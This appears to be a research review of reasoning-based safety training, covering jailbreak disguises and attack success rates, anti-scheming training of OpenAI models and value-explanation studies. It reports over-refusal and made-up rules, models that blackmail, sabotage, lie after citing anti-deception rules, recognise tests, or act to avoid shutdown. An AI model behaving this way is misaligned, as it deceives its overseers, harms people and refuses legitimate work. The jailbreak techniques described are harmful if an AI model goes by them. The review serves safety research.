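More refusal examples did not reliably help. With the large training set instead of the small one, the 8B refusal-trained model did better on past-tense questions (66% to 50%) but worse on role play (31.5% to 45.5%), the cipher (50% to 58%) and persuasion (84% to 92%). The large set also has six ordinary requests for every harmful one, compared with about three in the small set, which may have made the model less likely to refuse.

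### A bound on errors with new disguises

To explain these failures, Wang, Qin and colleagues borrow a result from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models that train on one kind of data and face another. In the informal version they use, which goes back to Ben-David and colleagues (2006), a model $M$ satisfies

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}}(M) \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{train}}(M) + d_M(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

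Here $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the error rate on requests like those in the training data, and $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$ is the error rate on disguised ones. $d_M$ measures how far apart the two kinds of request lie in the model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes while reading a prompt. The constant $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any one model of this type could make on both kinds.

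Suppose the training error is 3%, $\lambda$ is 2% and the distance is 5%. The error on disguised requests can then be at most 10%. If the distance is 60%, the limit rises to 65%, which allows many failures but doesn't imply that they will occur. Refusal training easily reduces the training error, since the 8B model complied with only 3.5% of plain harmful requests, but a disguise raises the limit by increasing the distance.

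The researchers compressed the activations of one layer into two dimensions and looked at where each group of prompts fell, instead of calculating $d_M$. In the refusal-trained model, plain harmful requests formed their own group, but disguised ones overlapped with ordinary helpful requests. In the model trained on reasoning, nearly all disguised requests lay apart from helpful ones and closer to the plain harmful ones. This fits their explanation, but the projection keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. Groups that overlap in it may still be separable in the full representation, as Klerings and colleagues found when a probe detected harm regardless of a request's grammar.

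The bound also counts only harmful compliance as an error. A model could shrink the distance by representing every strangely worded prompt as harmful, and the picture would not show this because it included only ordinary helpful requests.

### Results by disguise

The following attack success rates come from models trained on the large set, with one response per prompt.

| Test | Prompts | 8B, direct refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, direct refusals | 70B, reasoning |
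|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 200 | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Role play | 200 | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Pretended cipher | 200 | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 100 | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 50 | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

Reasoning helped on every disguise, in most cases by far more than chance could explain. The clearest improvement was on the cipher, where the attack success rate fell from 58% to zero. None of the 200 prompts succeeded, which would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 1.5%. The cipher was only a pretense, so this result is evidence about an unusual framing and is little evidence about decoding. Persuasive prompts succeeded 22 times in 50, down from 46, so the model still complied almost half the time. When a persuasive prompt gives an apparently good reason to comply, writing out that reason may not expose what is wrong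 with it.

The 70B refusal-trained model did worse than the 8B one on role play and the cipher. This resembles Wei and colleagues' finding that more capable models can be easier to attack, but the two models also differed in training. Training adjusted all the weights of the 8B model but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the 70B model.

With the large training set, reasoning training's advantage on role play and the cipher also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Alibaba's Qwen2 7B. On the cipher, attack success fell from 87.5–92% to 3.5% or less. But after training on the small set, Gemma complied with more plain harmful requests if it had learned reasoning (39%) than if it had learned direct refusals (30.5%).

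After reasoning training, the Llama models' average scores on coding, mathematics and tool use rose slightly, from 49.1% to 51.4% for the 8B model and from 73.5% to 76.2% for the 70B. But none of these tests contains harmless requests that look dangerous, so the study does not show whether the safer models also refuse more of those requests.

Besides reasoning, the two copies also differed in the information they were trained on. GPT-4o's traces contain explanations of why a request is harmful, which its short refusals lack. The reasoning copy may therefore have learned new judgments from GPT-4o, a stronger model, as well as drawing on what it already knew.

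### From a correct judgment to a refusal

The researchers tested the parts of their guidelines by training three 8B models on the small set, with LoRA.

| Training | Plain requests | Role play | Pretended cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusals | 7.5% | 31.5% | 50% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Reasoning with self-criticism and safety scores | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| The same, with a final check of the scores | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

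Step-by-step reasoning by itself almost eliminated the cipher failures but made no real difference to role play. With self-criticism added, the model sometimes described its draft as extremely harmful, gave it a safety score of 0.0 and answered anyway. The final check had the model state its lowest score and refuse on that basis, which removed more than half of the remaining role-play failures. This suggests the model failed on role play partly because it did not act on correct judgments in its reasoning. The ablation did not include past-tense or persuasive prompts, where the full method was weakest.

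A harder test used an automated attack called PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting a request in light of earlier failures. The target had to withstand at least 60 prompts for each of 50 harmful tasks. The 8B reasoning model failed on 68% of the tasks, and the refusal-trained model failed on 96%. Most successful attacks invented a role or scenario, so the researchers wrote another guideline about recognizing these and, without any retraining, placed it before each prompt at test time.

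| Model | PAIR success, no added guideline | PAIR success, added guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, direct refusals | 96% | 96% |
| 70B, direct refusals | 94% | 84% |
| 8B, reasoning | 68% | 14% |
| 70B, reasoning | 58% | 4% |

The same sentence of advice greatly helped the models that had learned to reason from guidelines but did not help the small refusal-trained model. A developer could use such advice to respond to a new disguise in hours, but would still be handling disguises one at a time as they appeared. The researchers needed to see the attacks first, and they measured the gain against the same kind of attack. They also did not report whether the warning about invented roles made the model refuse harmless fiction.

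### Defenses that train internal representations

Reasoning is one of several ways to make a model represent disguised requests more like plain ones. Representation rerouting (RR) trains a model to divert its internal states when it starts to produce harmful content. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the internal states during training in ways that encourage harmful answers, and teaches the model to behave safely anyway. Neither method needs the model to write anything before it answers.

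Wang, Qin and colleagues compared their method with published RR and LAT models. All three started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety.

| Test | Starting model | Reasoning | RR | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Pretended cipher | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Past tense | 21% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Persuasion | 32% | 26% | 4% | 2% |

On persuasion, the reasoning model failed on 13 of 50 prompts and the starting model on 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. RR failed on two and LAT on one. Reasoning had helped a base model a lot, but it helped much less when the starting model already had good safety training, except on past-tense questions. The researchers attribute the gap to their narrow guidelines, which do not mention historical context or user intent, and suggest combining the methods.

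RR and LAT do better on unfamiliar disguises in this comparison, but it tests finished models trained on different data and doesn't measure how often they refuse harmless requests. A defense that reacts to harmful-looking internal states might also block a novelist's or a historian's question. With a reasoning model, developers can at least look for the mistake in the written reasoning.

### Fewer examples and a different teacher

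Later training recipes mostly change where the reasoning comes from and how much of it a model needs. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,000 examples for models that already reason. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, each with a written policy, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered each request with the matching policy provided. GPT-4o then scored the results for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. The researchers took the 2,368 examples with full marks on all three and cut them to 1,000, keeping a balance of categories and sources.

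Fine-tuning on this set raised the share of safe responses by an average of 40 percentage points across five open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Training an 8B model took 45 minutes on eight workstation graphics cards. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of harmful requests in elaborate disguises, the success rate of attacks on the 8B model fell from 46.8% to 7.2%.

Wang, Tu and colleagues also trained on the examples with the reasoning removed, which gives another comparison between reasoning and direct refusals. The table shows attack success rates averaged over four benchmarks, most of which consist of undisguised requests.

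| Starting model | Before training | STAR-1 with reasoning | STAR-1 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, 1.5B | 64.2% | 9.7% | 45.9% |
| Reasoning model, 7B | 54.6% | 6.7% | 20.8% |
| Reasoning model, 8B | 44.3% | 5.4% | 10.5% |
| Chat model, Qwen 1.5B | 18.4% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Chat model, Qwen 7B | 19.3% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Chat model, Llama 8B | 15.0% | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Training on the traces clearly helped reasoning models. Ordinary chat models did better when trained on direct refusals, and the Llama chat model trained this way complied with just 0.4% of WildJailbreak requests. The Llama 3.1 results, which seem to point the other way, came from base models with no safety training, whereas these chat models already had plenty. The main STAR-1 set also contains no harmless requests, so a chat model that learns only its 1,000 short refusals may simply refuse more of everything.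 The researchers do not give over-refusal rates for these variants.

The reasoning models did refuse some harmless requests. Adding as many as 915 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones reduced the over-refusal rate from 31.1% to 21.9% on average across two models, but raised the attack success rate from 6% to 9.7%.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *THINKSAFE* that training a model on reasoning traces written by another model, such as DeepSeek-R1, can harm its general ability, because it must learn an unfamiliar style of reasoning along with the refusals. They instead train the model on traces it writes itself. They tell a frozen copy of the model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, collect the resulting reasoning, discard whatever Llama Guard classifies as unsafe, and train the model on the rest without that instruction. For harmless requests, the model answers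 normally.

The argument has a simple mathematical core. Let $p$ be the student's distribution over answers to a prompt, $\alpha$ the share of its answers that pass the safety filter, and $p^{+}$ its distribution over those that pass. For any training distribution $r$ made up of passing answers, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

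The first part is the same for every choice of $r$. The second is zero only if $r$ equals $p^{+}$, so training on the student's own safe answers changes the student least. The hint shifts those answers somewhat, so the real method is an approximation. The formula describes how much of the old model is preserved, and safety has to be measured separately.

Lee and colleagues compared the training methods on 8B reasoning models and, unlike the Llama 3.1 study, measured both kinds of error. Their direct-refusal method puts a short, fixed thought before each refusal.

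| Training | Qwen3 8B: WildJailbreak attack success | Qwen3 8B: over-refusal | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B: WildJailbreak attack success | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 0.4% | 49.7% | 0.4% |
| Direct refusals | 28.1% | 37.6% | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| STAR-1 | 29.3% | 6.8% | 17.6% | 12.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.4% | 1.2% | 21.2% | 1.6% |

On Qwen3, training on direct refusals gave the worst combination of results, with modest protection and refusals of more than a third of the harmless prompts. ThinkSafe did best on Qwen3, while on the DeepSeek model STAR-1 blocked more attacks but also refused more harmless prompts. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals, the average of their four error rates rose from 19.1% to 33.7% on the DeepSeek 8B model but fell from 29.6% to 27.0% on the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B.

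A model can reason its way to a refusal after a hint, which supports the claim that it holds unused safety knowledge. But the hint also reveals that the request is harmful, which is the hardest thing for the model to recognize because the disguise hides it. Lee and colleagues note that the method depends on earlier safety training and might not work on a base model. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) has since used ThinkSafe as the starting point for a narrower task, teaching a model which requests to refuse within a single broad topic.

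STAR-1's results vary considerably with the training setup. For the 7B DeepSeek model, STAR-1's creators reported a WildJailbreak attack success rate of 12.4%, but Lee and colleagues, who used LoRA, measured 48.8%. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 30%. Small differences between recipes therefore mean little unless the same team trained and tested all the recipes.

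Zhang and colleagues also found that STAR-1 models were poor judges of safety. When judging whether answers were safe, a 14B model scored 71.1 before STAR-1 training and 53.9 after it, while random guessing scored 60.4. They then trained the original model only to criticize its own answers, using critiques written by Claude Sonnet 4. On Fortress, a jailbreak benchmark absent from the training data, attack success was 52.6% for the original model, 28.2% after STAR-1 and 19.2% after training on critiques. When they kept the verdicts but removed the explanations, attack success rose to 46.8%. Training on explanations of what is wrong with an answer thus helped much more against new disguises than training on verdicts alone. As with OpenAI's grader, judging a finished answer may also be easier than judging a disguised request.

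### Harder prompts and the circuits of refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, repeated the basic comparison on three base models and also measured over-refusal. They used the same 20,000 prompts with and without reasoning chains from GPT-4o. They also tried ORPO, a form of preference training in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Their version of StrongREJECT has 420 prompts, some plain and some disguised with common role-play or encoding tricks. WildJailbreak has 2,000 prompts with more elaborate disguises.

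| Model and training | WildJailbreak attack success | StrongREJECT attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, direct | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
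| Qwen3 8B, direct | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models, which eases part of the concern about the Llama 3.1 study. It also helped Llama and Gemma a lot with the common disguises, but it made little difference to any model on WildJailbreak. The earlier ablation suggests a possible reason, since step-by-step reasoning without a final safety check hardly helped with role play there either. ORPO gave much better protection on WildJailbreak without any reasoning, although its training data were not an exact match. The over-refusal measure searched for stock refusal phrases, so it could miss refusals that a reasoning model words differently.

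Nguyen and colleagues then examined how each kind of training changed the models internally. They computed a "refusal direction" for each model, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions after direct-refusal training and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after reasoning training. They also used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see which parts change the outcome. In Llama trained on direct refusals, the component they found with the strongest effect was an attention head, which moves information between tokens, and it worked against refusal. After reasoning training, it was a late feed-forward layer, which processes each token position separately, and it promoted refusal. In Qwen3, feed-forward layers had the most influence after every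 kind of training.

Reasoning training therefore changes the refusal mechanism as well as adding text before the refusal. But a different mechanism isn't necessarily safer. ORPO resisted far more attacks even though its refusal direction was close to that of direct refusals.

### Unsafe habits from the base model

A student model trained on a stronger model's reasoning keeps some of what it learned before. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on traces from seven reasoning models. Only the teachers were given the safety policies. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not consistently produce safer students. Weak teachers damaged their students' general ability. A 14B student lost about half of its score on math and knowledge tests after learning from a 1.5B teacher.

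The researchers then drew eight responses to each harmful prompt. In a significant share of the cases where a student model's single response was unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe responses often included reasoning about safety too. So reasoning training reduces the unreliability that best-of-N sampling had exposed in refusal-trained models, but doesn't eliminate it.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with the chat model it had been before training and found that their internal states at the last token were more similar when the student's response was unsafe. They used this to build a filter that draws eight responses and keeps the one whose internal state is least similar to the earlier model's. Averaged over the combinations of teacher and student, the filter cut attack success by 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark. After another round of reinforcement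 learning, it still cut attack success by 22% to 48%. Choosing a response at random made almost no difference, and choosing the one in which the student was most confident increased attack success considerably.

Unsafe answers may resemble the earlier model's behavior simply because safety training mostly taught the students to refuse. Any helpful answer, harmful or not, would then look more like the earlier model, and a filter that prefers unfamiliar responses could favor refusals in general. The researchers checked usefulness on math and general-knowledge questions, where average scores fell by 8% and 11%, but neither test includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. The filter did almost nothing when it compared ordinary chat models with their own base models, which suggests that the effect is specific to students trained on reasoning.

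Reasoning training still helped against PAIR, an adaptive attack. The attack's success rate fell from 68% to 18% on a 7B student model and from 88% to 68% on a 1B student model. The filter barely improved either result.

### How far the results carry

All these experiments used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and most used fewer than 15 billion. How model size affects the benefit of reasoning is unclear. In the STAR-1 comparison, the benefit shrank from 36 percentage points at 1.5B to 5 at 8B, but in the Llama 3.1 study it was larger at 70B than at 8B. The STAR-1 figures come mostly from plain requests, which larger models handle well anyway, so they are weaker evidence about disguised ones.

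Most of the recipes also stop after supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI follows it with a large amount of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can matter more than the choice of fine-tuning examples. On Fortress, Zhang and colleagues' 14B model had an attack success rate of 28.2% after fine-tuning on STAR-1, 12.2% after reinforcement learning without safety fine-tuning first, and 7.8% after both. The failure rates of small fine-tuned models therefore likely overstate those of a frontier model.

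The choice of judge may have the opposite effect, making models look safer than they are. Wang, Qin and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Pathmanathan and Huang all used Llama Guard both to select training data and to grade the finished models. If Llama Guard missed some harmful responses when selecting the data, a model could learn to give similar responses, and Llama Guard might miss those too.

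OpenAI begins deliberative alignment with a model that has had no safety training. The main Llama 3.1 comparison did the same, so its large gains on role play and the pretended cipher are more relevant than the results from the other starting point. A frontier developer should expect reasoning alone to help least against persuasion, which remained the weakest point at both model sizes and from both starting points.

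## Whether the policy text matters or only the thinking

Wang, Qin and colleagues taught Llama models to reason, using guidelines that didn't list forbidden subjects. These models were better at refusing disguised harmful requests than copies trained on direct refusals. The detailed policy in deliberative alignment might therefore add little to the benefit of reasoning before answering.

Deliberative alignment gives a model rules and a chance to reason before it answers. If the policy includes the reasons for its rules, the model learns those too. An experiment can isolate the effect of one of these three factors by changing it and holding the other two fixed. Few experiments do this cleanly, and most of those that come close concern content moderation or misconduct by AI agents, so their results apply to disguised requests only by analogy.

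### Varying the thinking and varying the text

Researchers can isolate the effect of thinking by giving a model the same written rules every time and varying how much it deliberates about them. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) describes a method called Align3, in which a model reasons about a behavioral specification and a safety specification and then makes an overall revision. The model performed worst with none of these steps, and leaving out any one of them lowered its scores. Written rules evidently help a model less when it doesn't reason about how to apply them.

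The thinking may not have to be in words, provided that training has taught the model to use other computation before its verdict. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) trained a guardrail model, which checks conversations for violations, to compress its deliberation into ten latent tokens, internal states that never become text. Their four-billion-parameter model reached 84.5% average accuracy on tests with policies supplied at the time of use, and ran about 11 times as fast as a similar-sized model that writes out its reasoning.

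In *UniGuard* (2026), adding written policies to the training data of a 0.6-billion-parameter guardrail raised its score from 64.78 to 70.26 on the benchmark the policies came from. Its scores on two other benchmarks rose only slightly. The small model seems to have learned the rules of one domain without getting much better at applying rules in general.

### Models that read the policy each time

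After deliberative alignment, a model has to recall its policy from memory, whereas the gpt-oss-safeguard models are given a policy to read with each case. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight versions, 120b and 20b, named for their approximate sizes in billions of parameters. Each takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict and its reasoning. The models label text for moderators and are not meant to chat with users. A gaming forum, for example, could write its own policy on posts about cheating and revise it without retraining the model.

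OpenAI first developed this approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning on labeling tasks, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. This training gives a model practice in applying policies, whatever policy it later receives.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the safeguard models with the ordinary gpt-oss models they were trained from. Both kinds read the policy and can reason, so the differences between them reflect the extra training. The F1 score in the table combines the share of flagged texts that were violations with the share of violations the model found.

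| Model | Correct under every policy supplied | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The extra training helped most when the models had to apply several policies at once, adding 11 to 14 points compared with 2.5 to 4.2 points on the other two tests. The low scores in the first column partly reflect strict marking, since one wrong judgment makes the whole answer count as wrong. If a model judges each of $K$ policies correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets them all right with probability $p^K$. A model that was 95% accurate on each of 15 policies would score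 46%.

OpenAI reports that reasoning helps the models generalize to newly written policies, but it doesn't state how much its test policies differed from those in training. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests unfamiliar policies more directly. It pairs 1,000 conversations with 3,000 policies averaging about 20 rules each, and asks models to name exactly the rules that a conversation violates. At the easiest level, the model can check each rule separately. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions. The hardest level keeps that structure but rewrites the policy in invented concepts, so ordinary ideas about safety no longer help.

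GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, was exactly right in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases at the three levels. If each policy had 20 independent rules, these scores would correspond to about 97%, 95% and 90% accuracy per rule. The drop between the last two levels suggests that models rely partly on prior knowledge of harm to interpret a policy, so a policy text may work best when it organizes familiar ideas.

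OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The text of the rules is therefore unnecessary when good examples are plentiful. OpenAI also acknowledges that the gpt-oss-safeguard models are slow and take a lot of computation to run. It uses smaller classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner will examine, but safety reasoning has still used as much as 16% of total computation in some launches.

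The models' reasoning can also include made-up material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they are reading. So recalling rules from memory can't be the only cause of made-up rules like the one that led o1 to refuse help with a study plan. Being good at applying policies also doesn't make a model hard to trick. In a chat test where users tried to override the system's instructions, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted in 51% of cases, compared with 64% for the ordinary 20b model.

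### Training o3 and o4-mini against covert rule-breaking

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, applied deliberative alignment to a different problem, scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) measures a simpler stand-in, covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

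The policy for this study was at most a page long. Its first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules require the model to report violations, treat uncertain cases as violations, and refuse and alert someone if it cannot comply. It also includes general principles, such as sharing intentions openly and accepting no rationalization for breaking the rules.

Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn described the training data in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025). In the core tasks, the model could finish its work only by breaking a rule, and it was supposed to stop and say so. A model could pass these tasks by refusing everything, so the researchers added nearly identical ones with a conflict that the model could resolve honestly. The training then followed the usual steps of deliberative alignment. The researchers fine-tuned the model only on examples in which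 it both avoided covert action and reasoned about the policy.

The training covered one narrow type of covert rule-breaking. The 26 test evaluations, with more than 180 environments, covered a wider range, including sabotage, deliberate underperformance, cheating on tasks and misreporting of facts. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. On a separate set of conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary use, although OpenAI measured this differently.

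The models did not have the policy text during these tests, but they cited its rules in most of their reasoning, often by label, so they had learned the text. The researchers then trained one model further on coding, using over 100 times as much computation as the anti-scheming training. The share of reasoning that cited the policy fell from 81.5% to 65.8%, and the rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the rate before the anti-scheming training.

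The models often cite the policy, but this doesn't prove that its text caused the improvement, because the researchers had selected training examples that mentioned it. Practice on the tasks, with rewards for honest behavior, could have produced some of the same change. Researchers could measure the text's effect by comparing these models with copies trained on the same tasks and rewards but without the policy.

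The remaining failures also show that a model can learn a rule without following it. Sometimes the models ignored the policy, or cited the rule against deception and then lied anyway. In rare cases a model misquoted the first rule as an instruction to lie. Hobbhahn thought some of this looked like motivated reasoning, in which a model's goal of finishing its task leads it to find an argument for doing so.

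Another explanation for the lower rates is that the models had learned to recognize tests. After anti-scheming training, o3 explicitly stated that a situation was a test of alignment or honesty in about 5% of cases, roughly twice as often as before. When researchers removed such statements from the models' reasoning, covert actions rose from 13% to 24% in one set of cases. Inserting them in another set lowered the rate from 24% to 18%. Recognizing tests therefore affects behavior, though Hobbhahn thought this very likely could not explain the whole improvement. Reinforcement learning without any safety training also raised test recognition in another OpenAI model, from 2% to 20.6%.

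### Teaching reasons and teaching examples

Anthropic tested whether models learn more from examples of good behavior or from the reasons for it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of cases on average.

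The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined very similar temptations. To generate the responses for a second training set, they added instructions to the system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to be open about uncertainty. They deleted those instructions before training, much as OpenAI deletes its policy. The AI behaved well in both sets, but in the second it also discussed its values and explained its choice.

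In a third set, it was the user who faced an ethical dilemma and wanted advice. Claude drafted an answer, then rewrote it while referring to the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document about Claude's values.

| Training data | Approximate size | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
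| The same, enlarged | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

The advice data achieved the same result as the largest set of similar dilemmas with about 1/28 as much text, even though the model never practiced the situation it was tested on. That makes the advice data better evidence of generalization. But the rewrite may have improved the answers in ways other than adding reasons, so the fall from 19% to 1% doesn't measure the effect of reasons alone.

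The researchers had turned extended thinking off, so none of these datasets included private reasoning traces. The reasons appeared in the visible answers. The gain therefore did not depend on a hidden trace, but the model could still work through its options in visible text before acting. In an example from after the advice training, it did so at length.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tried a much simpler version in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on math solutions with boxed final answers, then checked whether it boxed its answers to other kinds of questions. It did so 10.3% of the time after training on examples alone, and 94.5% of the time when every training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer. The rate stayed as high when the researchers excluded the boxed answers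 from the training signal.

That sentence states a rule without giving a reason for it, so the experiment is evidence for the value of stating rules. The control result doesn't fit either explanation well. A neutral sentence saying that the question belonged to a larger set of problems, with no mention of boxes, produced boxing 62.5% of the time. It achieved more than 60% of the gain from the real rule, and the researchers cannot explain why. Other filler sentences produced rates as low as 21.5%. Some of the apparent effect of policy text may come from putting almost any fixed text before the answer.

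Chloe Li's team at the Anthropic Fellows Program separated reasons from examples more directly. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the team had a model read synthetic memos, reports and articles about its specification before it saw any examples of behavior. In a demonstration, two identical models learned the same preferences among cheeses, but one had read documents attributing these preferences to pro-American values and the other had read documents attributing them to affordability. The first model then took more pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in fields such as art and fashion. Since the examples were the same, the explanations determined how each model generalized.

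The team also tested models that learn they are about to be shut down and could take harmful action to prevent it. Training on documents about the specification first reduced misaligned behavior from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B. Deliberative alignment reduced it to 14% and 48%, respectively, but this comparison left out reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's full method relies on heavily. The improvement can also wear off with further training. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training two of the team's models on harmless, unrelated examples, running each test once. The model that had learned only from examples lost up to 88% of its improvement, while the one that had first been trained on the documents lost up to 39%.

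OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports results that point the other way. Researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, including why they rejected the alternative. The model did better on multiple-choice questions close to those documents. On realistic agent tests, its average score did not differ significantly from that of a model trained without the documents, or even one trained on stories about misbehaving AIs. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents and stories based on Claude's constitution, and found that the benefits of such documents survived reinforcement learning. OpenAI's documents did not describe the model's own specification, and the model had no other safety training for them to reinforce, which may account for the difference.

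Training that rewards good behavior can also generalize without teaching the reasons for it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. The model outperformed an equally trained baseline on 44 of 53 independent evaluations and averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It received scores without explanations, although it may have worked out its own reasons in order to score well.

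Good behavior can therefore carry over without explanations. Explanations seem to help most when a model learns by imitation, because the same examples fit many possible rules and an explanation narrows the choice. The closest evidence on disguised requests is consistent with this, since the critiques that Zhang, Chen and colleagues used for training lost most of their benefit without the explanations.

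### The dispute over written rules

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that deliberative alignment works for everyday refusals but objects to it as a main strategy. He fears that OpenAI is reducing alignment to not technically breaking rules written in English. He thinks the method helps a well-intentioned model avoid mistakes within a written framework, but only helps a badly intentioned one do the wrong thing. He compares it to telling someone to slow down and follow a manual of regulations, which works if the person and the manual agree about what is right. A commenter on his post adds that a model can't tell from a rule against causing some harm how to treat an action with a small chance of causing it, or what to do when forced to choose between two forbidden actions.

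In the anti-scheming study, the researchers first trained o4-mini to pursue a secret goal of sabotaging GPT-5, then gave it the anti-scheming training. It then attempted sabotage much less often. In some of the remaining cases, it reasoned that the policy prohibited covert sabotage, so it announced the sabotage, carried it out and emailed people to let them know. In doing so, it was following the policy text, which was mostly about secrecy. Hobbhahn counted this as progress because people can respond to sabotage they know about.

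Models can follow rules too literally, but they can also reinterpret them to excuse harmful actions. Li's team found that models trained on rules alone tended to do the latter. For example, a model might describe its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent.

Anthropic has moved toward explaining its values. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said it wanted models to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules." In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct any such rules itself, and to act well in cases the rules don't anticipate. The document still includes a few absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints.

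Defenders of written rules value being able to inspect and correct them. A developer who disagrees with a gpt-oss-safeguard verdict can read the reasoning, find the clause responsible and rewrite it the same day. Zhang, He and colleagues argue that explicit policies make safety standards traceable and accountable. Values a model has absorbed from thousands of documents are much harder to check. Astral Codex Ten adds that a written specification draws attention to whose instructions should come first, the company's, the government's or the user's, and outsiders can debate the answer only if it is written down.

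A policy can also include a default for cases it doesn't cover. Under the anti-scheming policy, the model should assume that an uncertain case is a violation. This makes sense for deception, which an honest assistant seldom needs, but it would make a general chatbot wrongly refuse many requests.

Li's team compared specifications, and the results partly support both positions. Rules given with the values behind them generalized better than rules alone, as the critics would expect. But concrete guidance also worked better than a general instruction to behave like an ethical human, so broad values do not fully replace detail.

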